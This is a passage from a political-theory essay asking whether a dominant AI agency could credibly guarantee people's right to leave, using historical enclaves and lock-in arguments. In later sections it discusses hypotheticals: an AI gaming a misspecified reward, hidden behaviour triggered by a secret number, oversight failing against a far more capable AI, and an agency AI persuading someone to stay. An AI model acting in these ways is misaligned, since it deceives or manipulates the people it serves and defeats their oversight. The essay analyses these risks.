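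More than 50,000 settlers moved onto the land. Kiowa landholdings fell by over 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*, though that period began well before the ruling. In the 1950s and 1960s Congress went further and ended its recognition of more than 100 tribes, though it later restored recognition to many of them.

The courts later restored part of what they had lost. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sex crimes. He argued that the state had no power to try him because the crimes took place on the reservation that the United States had promised the Creek Nation in the 1830s. Oklahoma replied that the reservation had ceased to exist long ago. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled for McGirt by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress could have abolished the reservation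 but had never clearly said it was doing so. Other courts soon applied the same reasoning to neighbouring nations, and most of eastern Oklahoma turned out to be reservation land. Federal or tribal authorities now prosecute serious crimes that Native Americans commit there.

*McGirt* left Congress's power to break treaties intact but requires Congress to break them openly, in words the public can read. Ignoring a reservation for a century does not abolish it. Later rulings have limited the recovery. In 2022 the Supreme Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. In 2025 Oklahoma's own Supreme Court held that the state could tax the income of a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the Creek reservation.

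The US federal government recognises more than 570 tribes today, and many run their own courts and police. They survived as governments partly because their members kept organising, gained the vote and went on bringing cases. They could still cite their treaties when judges became more willing to apply them.

### An exemption for Amish teenagers

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Amish children could leave school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required children to attend until they were 16, and had fined three fathers five dollars each for not complying. The fathers argued that high school would draw their children away from the faith and endanger their salvation.

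The Supreme Court agreed that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom covered the Amish. It reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers already received at home, and that requiring those years might destroy the community. A later Supreme Court could revoke the exemption, although Wisconsin could not.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had told the trial court that she objected to high school, so he agreed to the exemption for her father and wanted judges to ask the other children. A child might wish to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote, and leaving school early could rule that out for good. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had shown any disagreement between them and their children, though nobody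 had asked most of the children. A court can thus protect a community from the state without learning whether its youngest members want the exemption, even though the exemption directly affects whether they could ever leave.

The exemption has grown stronger recently. In 1990 the Supreme Court largely stopped requiring states to excuse religious believers from general laws, but it left *Yoder* in place. In June 2025 it relied heavily on *Yoder* when it let parents in Maryland withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. That December it told a lower court to reconsider whether New York could make Amish schools enforce its vaccination rules, in light of the Maryland ruling.

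The government loses little by tolerating the Amish, who are peaceful, mostly support themselves and do not try to convert anyone. The judges in *Yoder* were plainly impressed by this and by three centuries of Amish history. They added that a group claiming to have recently discovered a better way of raising children could not have made the same case. The valley's families might have trouble meeting that test, because AI is too new for anyone to have a long tradition of refusing it.

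### An island that India leaves alone

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have made no agreement with anyone. Estimates of their population range from about 50 to 200, and outsiders do not know what they call themselves. In 1880 a British officer carried off two adults and four children. The adults soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents. Indian officials visited many times, bringing coconuts, from 1967 until the 1990s, when the government gave up trying to establish contact.

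A 1956 regulation lets India close off the land of aboriginal tribes in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, and nobody may now go within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island. When the islanders killed an American missionary, John Chau, in 2018, India did not prosecute them or recover his body. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed there.

India could quickly end this isolation. The islanders cannot appeal to its courts, which they presumably do not know exist. They have no foreign protector, although campaigners abroad would object. They depend on a policy that officials in Delhi could change. It has lasted because many of those officials think contact would be wrong. The islanders probably have no immunity to diseases such as measles and influenza. India also gains almost nothing from the island, and a few patrols cost little.

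Great Nicobar, an island further south, is much more useful to India because it lies near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport, a power plant and a new town there. Some of the land came from a reserve of the Shompen, a few hundred hunter-gatherers who mostly avoid outsiders. In 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen. The government says the project will not displace them. The Shompen and the Sentinelese have similar legal protection, so the contrast suggests that North Sentinel is safe in large part because it is of no use to anyone else.

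Isolation also harms individuals. An unhappy teenager on North Sentinel does not know that another life is possible, and India, which protects her people, also keeps that information from her. It could tell her only by risking the lives of everyone on the island.

### A private city loses its charter

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. In 2013 Honduras amended its constitution to allow "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials), which could set their own taxes and regulations and have their own courts but remained subject to Honduran criminal law. The Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version in 2012, and Congress had then dismissed four of the judges responsible. Próspera's American owners say Honduras guaranteed them a stable legal framework for 50 years.

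Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that allowed them. The company responded by claiming up to 10.8 billion dollars, about a third of Honduras's yearly output, under a trade agreement between the United States and Central America. It filed the claim at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, an arbitration body that is part of the World Bank Group.

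In September 2024 a reconstituted Supreme Court went further than Congress and ruled the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera kept operating and said its treaty rights still protected it. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. When Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026, the court's ruling was in force and the company's claim was unresolved.

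The company can reasonably complain that it relied on a promise and lost the legal basis for its investment five years after Honduras approved the project. But Honduran voters also have a case, because the government that made the 50-year commitment had removed judges who stood in its way, and people living next to the zone feared losing their land. A promise to an enclave deserves less respect when the people who must keep it had no fair chance to refuse it.

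The investment treaty gave Próspera, unlike Hong Kong, recourse to an outside tribunal with the power to award money. Although the tribunal cannot restore the zone's charter, it can make abolition very expensive. That threat may help explain why Honduras had still not closed the zone more than three years after the repeal.

### Refusing a decision by a machine

A few laws already let people opt out of some kinds of automated rule. The broadest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

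An organisation may use such a decision only if it needs it for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then there must be safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the person's right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a bank relies heavily on it.

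Article 22 exempts people from little more than the last step of an automated process. A company may still collect their data and score them, and it avoids the rule if a human makes the final choice with the machine's advice. A tired official who approves 200 recommendations a day might technically comply if he has real authority to reject them. The exception for decisions that a law authorises would matter most under a central agency, because the agency would write the laws.

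Lawmakers can also narrow the right. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act now permits most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list when such decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right to refuse them.

In June 2023 about 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity". It includes protection from the abuse of personal data, security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. The right to a life offline is closest to what the valley's families want. It should give residents a constitutional argument for dealing with the canton without a computer or smartphone, for example by filing forms on paper. But it does not stop officials from feeding those forms into an AI system. It also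 binds the canton more directly than it binds private companies, and Geneva's voters could repeal it.

Neither right would give the valley its own courts. A woman there could use Article 22 to ask for a human to review her case, but she could not choose the valley's judge.

### What the survivors had in common

What a stronger power loses by leaving an enclave alone, such as taxes or safety, is easy to confuse with what it would gain by ending the enclave, such as land or political control.

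| Case | Outside guarantor | Cost of tolerating it | Gain from ending it | Independent courts | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hong Kong** | Britain, by treaty, with no means of enforcement | High in Beijing's eyes after 2019 | High: an end to organised opposition | Mostly, outside security cases | Political autonomy largely gone, commercial law intact |
| **Åland** | The League until 1946, and Sweden's continuing interest | Low | Low, though security fears are raising it | Yes | Intact |
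| **Native American nations** | None after the early 19th century | Low to moderate | High: land | Yes, but unwilling to overrule Congress | Most land lost, governments partly restored |
| **Amish schooling** | None | Low | Low | Yes | Intact |
| **North Sentinel** | None | Low | Low | Yes, but out of the islanders' reach | Intact |
| **Próspera** | Investment arbitrators, who can award money | Moderate: lost taxes and authority | Moderate: control, and a popular promise kept | In doubt, after Congress removed judges | Legal basis gone, zone still operating |

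The three enclaves that remain intact burdened the stronger power little and had little that it wanted. Where the power had more to gain, it broke its promise at least in part. Survival was much less closely linked to having an outside guarantor. The Amish and the Sentinelese survived without one, while Hong Kong and Próspera each had one and still lost their legal protection. The guarantors did provide a place to go or a claim for money.

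Independent courts helped when they had a rule to apply and the will to apply it. They saved the Amish exemption and revived the Creek reservation, but did not help Lone Wolf. Åland was the only one of the six cases in which the law also required the enclave's consent to any change in the terms and the state obeyed that law.

These six cases cannot show how often enclaves survive, because they were chosen for being well known, and communities that a stronger power destroyed early and completely rarely become well known. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four factors in the table. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

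Knowing the outcome can distort estimates of how much a stronger power gains by abolishing an enclave. Beijing abolished Hong Kong's political freedoms, which makes it easy to infer that it saw them as dangerous, but an observer in 2005 might well have rated that danger as low. Whether an enclave appears to have survived also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Hong Kong would have looked like a success in 2012, and Native American self-government might have looked over in 1930.

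### Which protections need an outside power

Even the enclaves without a formal guarantor benefited from a world of many states. If Wisconsin had kept prosecuting Amish parents, they could have left the country, as thousands of Mennonites left Canada over schooling in the 1920s. India would face criticism abroad if it landed soldiers on North Sentinel. Finland has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Sweden. These pressures are hard to measure and may have done little in any single year, but a fully unified order would have none of them. It would also have no outside arbitrators who could order Honduras to pay, and no other country to take in people from Hong Kong.

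Under a central agency, an enclave could still be protected by courts, by a veto, and by the fact that tolerating it does little harm and abolishing it would bring little gain. The valley would be fairly safe on the last two counts, because it threatens nobody and an agency that could draw on a whole planet's resources would gain almost nothing from 4,000 hectares of farmland. The island of engineers would be more like Hong Kong, because the agency might come to fear its skills and machines.

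But neither community controls how the agency sees it. Great Nicobar's people had not changed when India decided that it needed a port there. If the agency wanted the valley's river to cool a data centre, the families' peaceful record would not make the water less useful. The agency would also depend less on other people's cooperation than past governments did. China had to consider foreign investors and the United States needed willing settlers, but an agency with automated police and builders could clear the valley without asking anyone to take part.

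Among the protections in these cases, only a veto like Åland's is meant to hold even when the stronger power has a strong reason to override it. Finland is testing that veto now by asking the islanders for permission, which their parliament can refuse. The Kiowa also had a veto, in the clause that required three quarters of the men to sign, but Congress ignored it and the court allowed Congress to do so.

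## Can an agency with decisive power bind itself to let people go?

Åland's veto and the Kiowa's both had the force of law, but Finland went on obeying the first while Congress stopped obeying the second. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if others can rely on it because the promiser will later be unwilling or unable to break it. A central agency that nobody could resist could break any ordinary promise, even one it had made sincerely.

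### Why the stronger side's word is worth little

*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (James Fearon, 2002) lists 122 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter of them lasted two years or less, and a quarter lasted at least 15 years. The long wars are puzzling because a government could often offer the rebels' region self-government, which would spare both sides the losses of further fighting.

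Fearon's explanation is that the government offers autonomy while it is weak, and the rebels expect it to recover. Once they disarm, nothing will stop a stronger government from taking the autonomy back, so they reject a deal that would benefit them if it lasted. The problem is worst when both sides can foresee why the government would break its word. For example, if many people from the country's majority want to settle on the minority's land, both sides know that future governments will face pressure to let them.

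He had earlier applied the same reasoning to the break-up of Yugoslavia. In 1991 Croatia's leaders could not convince the Serb minority that they would respect its rights once the new state had a proper army. Some Serbs preferred to fight at once, while Croatia was still weak. Even a Croatian government with the best intentions would have had trouble persuading them, because they had to worry about what it could do ten years later.

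A unified order would be an extreme case of this. An ordinary government may grow weak again, giving the minority another chance to bargain, but a central agency with decisive power might never weaken.

### When nobody can revolt

Rulers have sometimes made their promises believable by giving away part of their power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop once the danger passed, and voting rights were much harder to take back. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927.

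Some invented numbers show how the model works. Each poor citizen earns 40 a year, and the elite can raise this to 60 by taxing itself. A revolt would destroy part of the economy but leave each poor citizen with 50 a year from then on, and the elite with nothing. Citizens can revolt only in certain years, perhaps when a lost war has weakened the government, and the elite pays them nothing in the others. If revolt is possible in a share *q* of all years, and people value future income as much as present income, then:

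*most that citizens can expect without the vote = 40 + 20 × q*

They will compare this with the 50 they could get by revolting.

| How often revolt is possible | Most that citizens can expect on average without the vote | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years in 10 | 56 | Pays in the dangerous years and keeps power |
| 1 year in 10 | 42 | Gives citizens the vote, which brings them 60 |
| Never | 40 | Pays nothing and keeps power |

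A frequent threat makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because citizens can trust an elite that will soon be in danger again to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. If the threat is rare, the elite has to share power because citizens wouldn't believe its promises to keep paying. If the threat disappears, citizens get neither money nor votes, because the elite no longer needs to promise them anything.

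Fear of revolt was not the only reason for these reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changes in the elites' values, rival parties' desire for new supporters and pressure from the middle class probably played a part too, but they think fear mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The timing of some reforms fits their view. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds a similar pattern in data on ethnic groups, showing that governments share power strategically when they anticipate conflict.

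Shared power can also be temporary. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) presents a later model in which redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup, so a very unequal country may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. The vote binds an elite only as long as the elite would lose more than it gained by taking the vote away.

The freedom to leave could replace the payments in this model. While an AI project still needed other countries' chip factories, or feared their missiles, it might offer them a real guarantee of exit in return for their cooperation. Once the project could disarm them, it would be in the table's bottom row. The countries would have to secure the guarantee before then, and it would have to keep working after they could no longer punish a breach.

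Goldstein and Salib think the threat might not disappear. New technology might put terrible weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, so leaders could have more to fear from citizens than they do now. AI agents with goals of their own might also come into conflict with the leaders who relied on them. Neither possibility would help the valley's farming families much. An order would probably take control of such weapons early, since controlling them is among the best reasons for having an order. AI agents that could threaten the agency would bargain for themselves and might not care whether a few hundred families could leave.

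On the other hand, an agency without rivals would have one less reason to hold on to people. *Ins and Outs of Separatist War* argues that whether a state uses force against secessionists, and how much, depends mainly on external security. Help from abroad makes a separatist movement harder to defeat, and an alliance with the state's enemies can provoke extreme violence. The central agency might let the valley go because it would lose little, with no foreign enemy to use the valley against it. But this indifference would not bind the agency, which could change its mind as soon as it wanted the river.

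### A constitution with a memory

AI might make it possible to ensure that a promise is kept without any threat behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They mention basic human rights as something people might want to protect this way, and a right of exit could be one of them. They say much less about whether anyone would build such an institution.

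The institution would first need an exact record of what its founders meant. A written constitution records little of what they thought, so later judges have to guess what they would have said about new problems. An AI could discuss many difficult cases with the founders and store its understanding of their answers. If scientists learned to copy human minds, the institution could also keep copies of the founders' minds to consult. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and letting them decide what the US Constitution means.

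It would then need to keep this record free of errors. Suppose a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of storing a particular digit wrongly. If three computers store the digit independently and the institution uses the majority's version, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in a million. With five computers, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. The institution could also keep copies in distant places so that the record survives an earthquake or a fire.

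The AIs that did the daily work would be harder to keep constant, because they would have to learn, and learning might change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask for its judgment. It could also present the facts to several copies, in a different order for each, and see whether they agreed. It could reset its workers often and have copies with less experience supervise them. If an argument kept changing the AIs' goals, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. A very cautious institution might stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress.

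Finally, the institution would have to avoid the usual ways that governments fall, such as foreign conquest, the death of a leader, or a coup backed by soldiers. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and AI soldiers that shared its goals would not turn on it. Its AIs would not age either, though this may matter less than it seems. According to an analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

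All this assumes that people learn to give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would be easier for a dominant institution than it might seem, because it could use AI of roughly human ability, test it for as long as it liked, and ban less careful competitors. They are fairly confident that goals could be stored and that the institution could defend itself once dominant, but less sure that its AIs would never drift from their goals.

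Their other main assumption, that the institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance", creates a difficulty for exit. To remain dominant, the institution would have to stop anyone from building a rival of similar strength, and it might have to stop people from travelling to parts of space it did not yet govern, where they could build one. It could relax the travel ban once it controlled everything within reach, but people could then travel only to places it already ruled. Such an institution could guarantee internal exit, opt-outs and enclaves for a million years, but it could hardly guarantee external exit, because its survival would depend on preventing it.

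Goldstein and Salib ask why a pluralistic society would agree to set up such an institution. Democracy is supposed to prevent anyone from gaining permanent control, and this institution would end that protection. People who disagree can already bind one another through contracts, laws and elections, which vary in how firmly they bind and for how long. AI could make a deal much firmer and longer-lasting, but Goldstein and Salib do not see why the parties would prefer that.

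Voters in a healthy democracy might well refuse, but their refusal would make little difference if one project had already taken control without asking them. A weak party may also have good reason to want an unusually strong deal. The Kiowa, for example, had a treaty with a clear condition and would have been much better off if the treaty had enforced itself. The stronger party gains from keeping its options open, so it will probably accept a self-enforcing deal only while it is still unsure of winning.

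### How small a risk is small enough?

A promise can look safe in any given year and still be unlikely to last. If the chance of revocation is the same every year, then:

*chance of lasting n years = (1 − yearly chance of revocation)ⁿ*

| Yearly chance of revocation | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
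| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

If the risk of revocation is 1% a year, the promise has a 37% chance of lasting a century, so a child born in the valley could easily outlive it. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the chance to 90%. A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million. Nobody could learn from experience alone that the risk was that low, because even a thousand years without a revocation would be consistent with a risk thousands of times higher.

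The real risk would also vary, jumping during a war or an epidemic and perhaps falling as the institution became more stable. Suppose it is 1% a year in the first century and falls by 90% each century after that. The promise then has about a 33% chance of lasting forever, and almost all the danger comes in the first hundred years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a ruling group could start with modest stability and add to it over time. If so, the right of exit would be least secure at the beginning, when people understood their AI systems least.

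These figures count only outright revocation. An agency could leave the promise in place and let it mean less and less.

### Three kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is a law guaranteeing exit, which the agency could later repeal. The founders might instead build an AI agency that has the power to hold people but does not want to use it. Or they might divide enforcement power among several holders, such as three institutions with separately built AIs, so that no single one could stop people from leaving.

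An agency that makes a revocable promise will probably also interpret it. It could decide that "free to leave" means "free to apply", with a three-year wait. An AI that wanted people to be able to leave would not look for excuses to keep them, but it might have learned a slightly wrong goal. For example, if its builders had rewarded it whenever someone moved out successfully, it might try to make the place people were leaving unpleasant. Restarting the original AI would not reveal the mistake, because the original would have the same goal. Three separately built AIs would be less likely to share an error, and a disagreement among them would be a useful warning. The rule could let a family go as soon as one AI approved, so that they would not have to wait years while the AIs disagreed.

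Any sensible right of exit also needs an exception for emergencies. If a deadly disease broke out in the valley, even Ruth would probably agree that nobody should leave for a month. But exceptions tend to grow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the dictators of ancient Rome as an example of emergency powers that worked for a time and later expanded. Power can also grow without an emergency, if legislatures keep giving a very capable AI more tasks because it did the earlier ones well.

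If the agency could revoke its promise to let people leave, it would be the one to declare an emergency and decide when it was over. An AI built to respect the right to leave would try to reopen the road out as soon as it safely could, but its builders would have had to decide in advance how much danger justified closing it. If they set the threshold too high, one infected traveller might start an epidemic, but if they set it too low, seasonal flu might close the road every winter.

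Dividing power could help a great deal if its holders judged independently. Suppose closing the road requires three institutions to agree, and each would wrongly agree in 10% of years. If their mistakes were unconnected, they would wrongly close it in only 0.1% of years. If the same false alarms misled all three, the figure would still be 10%. Rost expects this kind of shared failure when an AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it. Human institutions face several partly separate checks, such as having to explain their decisions and risking dismissal. Against a much more capable AI, these checks could all fail at once, because each depends on someone being able to judge what the AI has done. A quarantine that expired every month unless all three institutions renewed it would at least make them look at the evidence again.

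The valley's families would also want to know whether they could trust the arrangement, but reading a revocable promise would not tell them the agency's intentions. An AI might be easier to check than a human ruler in one way, since inspectors could study its internal computations and question many copies of it. However, the tests in *AGI and Lock-in* mostly rely on testers being about as capable as the AI. A few hundred farming families would not meet that condition, though an agency examining its own machines could.

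Even capable testers could miss bad behaviour that an AI shows only when given the factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could check the factors instantly, but testers who could not factor the number could not trigger the behaviour, and would have to find it by reading the AI's internal workings. Rost adds that better tools might make an AI's reasoning visible but not understandable, if it involved steps that no human mind could follow.

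The families would therefore need experts they trusted to be present when engineers built the AI. Those experts would also need to return from time to time, in case the agency later replaced the system it had shown them. Divided power would be somewhat easier to verify, because outsiders can count chips, soldiers and data centres, but they could not rule out a secret agreement among those who held the power, or a merger of the kind Dai describes.

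Whether divided power would still leave a singleton depends on what the holders could do together. If any two of the three institutions could overrule the third on every subject, all three would form a single agency, and two votes would be enough to abolish exit. If each had its own army and could shelter people from the other two, exit would be much safer, but there would be three highest powers instead of one, and they might restart the arms races that the order had ended.

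In an intermediate arrangement, each of the three institutions could open the road out of any enclave on its own, while they decided everything else together. This can protect internal exit within a singleton, because a family that moved from the valley to the city would remain under the institutions' joint authority and would not threaten it. Protecting external exit in the same way would end the singleton. If one institution could let the island's engineers leave for unclaimed space with their own superintelligence, the other two could no longer stop a rival from appearing.

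### The kind master

Even if the agency approved every request to leave for 200 years, its subjects could still be unfree under the republican theory of freedom in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit argues that people are unfree if they live under domination, which means that someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind, and so the slave has good reason to keep him in a good mood.

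Ruth could be in a similar position. If she can leave only with the agency's permission, she may be cautious even if the agency threatens no one. She may avoid criticising it in the year she plans to ask, and her parents may have taught her to speak politely about it long before that.

Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally. Rost doubts this could work when the ruler is an AI far more capable than its subjects. A legal power to overrule the AI is of little use if nobody could exercise it. Republicans usually respond to domination by changing an institution's rules or replacing its officials, but neither would close the gap in ability. Rost concludes that the problem calls for new political theory rather than better-designed institutions.

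One reply is that power is arbitrary only if its holder can use it at will. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that power is not arbitrary when effective and publicly known rules constrain it from outside. If the agency were unable to refuse Ruth's request to leave, she would not need anyone's permission and would have no reason to flatter it.

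This reply works better for divided enforcement than for an AI that wants to let people go. The AI's good will might be far more dependable than a human master's, but Ruth would still depend on it. With divided enforcement, another institution could open the road if the first one refused. Even then, someone would have to decide whether an outbreak justified a quarantine, so some discretion would remain. The rule would also cover only her departure, and in the city she would live under the same agency, which might still tax her or move her as it pleased.

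Pettit could also object that constraint is different from control. A rule that the founders imposed and nobody can alter restrains the agency, but it gives Ruth no more say over the agency than she had before.

### The cost of a rule that nobody can change

An unchangeable right of exit would itself be a form of lock-in, because later generations could not correct the founders' mistakes. Suppose the founders give the right to every "human being" and build an AI to enforce those words as they understood them. Fifty years later, almost everyone agrees that digital minds can suffer, but these minds still have no right to leave, and the AI blocks every attempt to give them one. A broader wording could be too generous. If every mind could leave with an equal share of the common resources, one person could make a billion copies of himself and take nearly everything.

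Germany's constitution has a milder form of permanence. Its "eternity clause", which Schmidt (2023) mentions in *The Freedom of Future People*, protects certain principles, including human dignity, from amendment. But human judges interpret the clause, and their views can change. Another article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. An AI that enforced the founders' exact intentions for a million years might allow neither kind of change.

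There is a good case for accepting some of this loss. A permanent right of exit would leave people most of the choices about how to live that a permanent state religion would take away. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that some stability may be needed to prevent worse values from becoming permanent later. Schmidt argues that future people's freedom matters as well as our own, and that protecting it can justify some limits on people alive today. On that view, today's voters could fairly lose the power to abolish exit, because their great-grandchildren would suffer the consequences. But those great-grandchildren would also lose something if they could not improve the rule.

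The founders could make only a small core permanent, such as a ban on holding adults by force except in quarantine. They could leave the definition of a person, the length of a quarantine and the division of resources open to amendment. Any change that narrowed the right to leave could require the enclaves' consent, as changes to Åland's autonomy require the islanders'. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

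The amendment process would then need protection of its own. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could run enough like-minded AIs to win any election. The founders would therefore have to say who could vote on amendments, one of the questions they would be most likely to get wrong.

### If people no longer want to leave

An agency could obey a permanent right of exit and still keep everyone, if it could talk them out of leaving. Suppose Ruth asks to leave. The agency's AI tells her she is free to go, then spends the evening discussing her plans with her, knowing that she worries about her mother's health and has never lived alone. By midnight she has decided to stay.

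Rules could cover such a conversation fairly well. Ruth could give her request to an official who must record it but may not discuss it. If she wanted advice, she could choose an AI built by a different institution, and the agency's own AI could speak to her only if she asked. Her mother should be free to plead with her, and even the agency should be free to tell her a relevant fact, such as that the city has no jobs for doctors.

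Slow persuasion over a lifetime would be much harder to regulate. Someone who grew up with an AI teacher and an AI companion, both built by the agency, might hear very few other views. If this lowered the share of young people who wanted to leave by 2 percentage points a year, it would fall by 20 points over ten years, but the effect might just as easily level off or fade.

A secure agency might not bother to control which ideas people hear. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that authoritarian governments often do, but that an institution run by loyal AIs would have much less need to, because its subjects could not threaten it whatever they believed. The valley's council would have a stronger motive, since it needs its doctors to stay.

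People might also remove the wish to leave from their own minds. Forethought expects that people will probably be able to edit their beliefs and preferences directly one day, and that a religious zealot could choose to make his faith unshakeable. If a young man in the valley did this on the day of his baptism, he would keep his right of exit but never want to use it. Bertram's objection to lifelong commitments is especially strong here, because an ordinary believer can lose his faith and this man could not. Letting him reverse the change later would not help, since he would never ask to. To protect his freedom to leave, the law would have to forbid the change.
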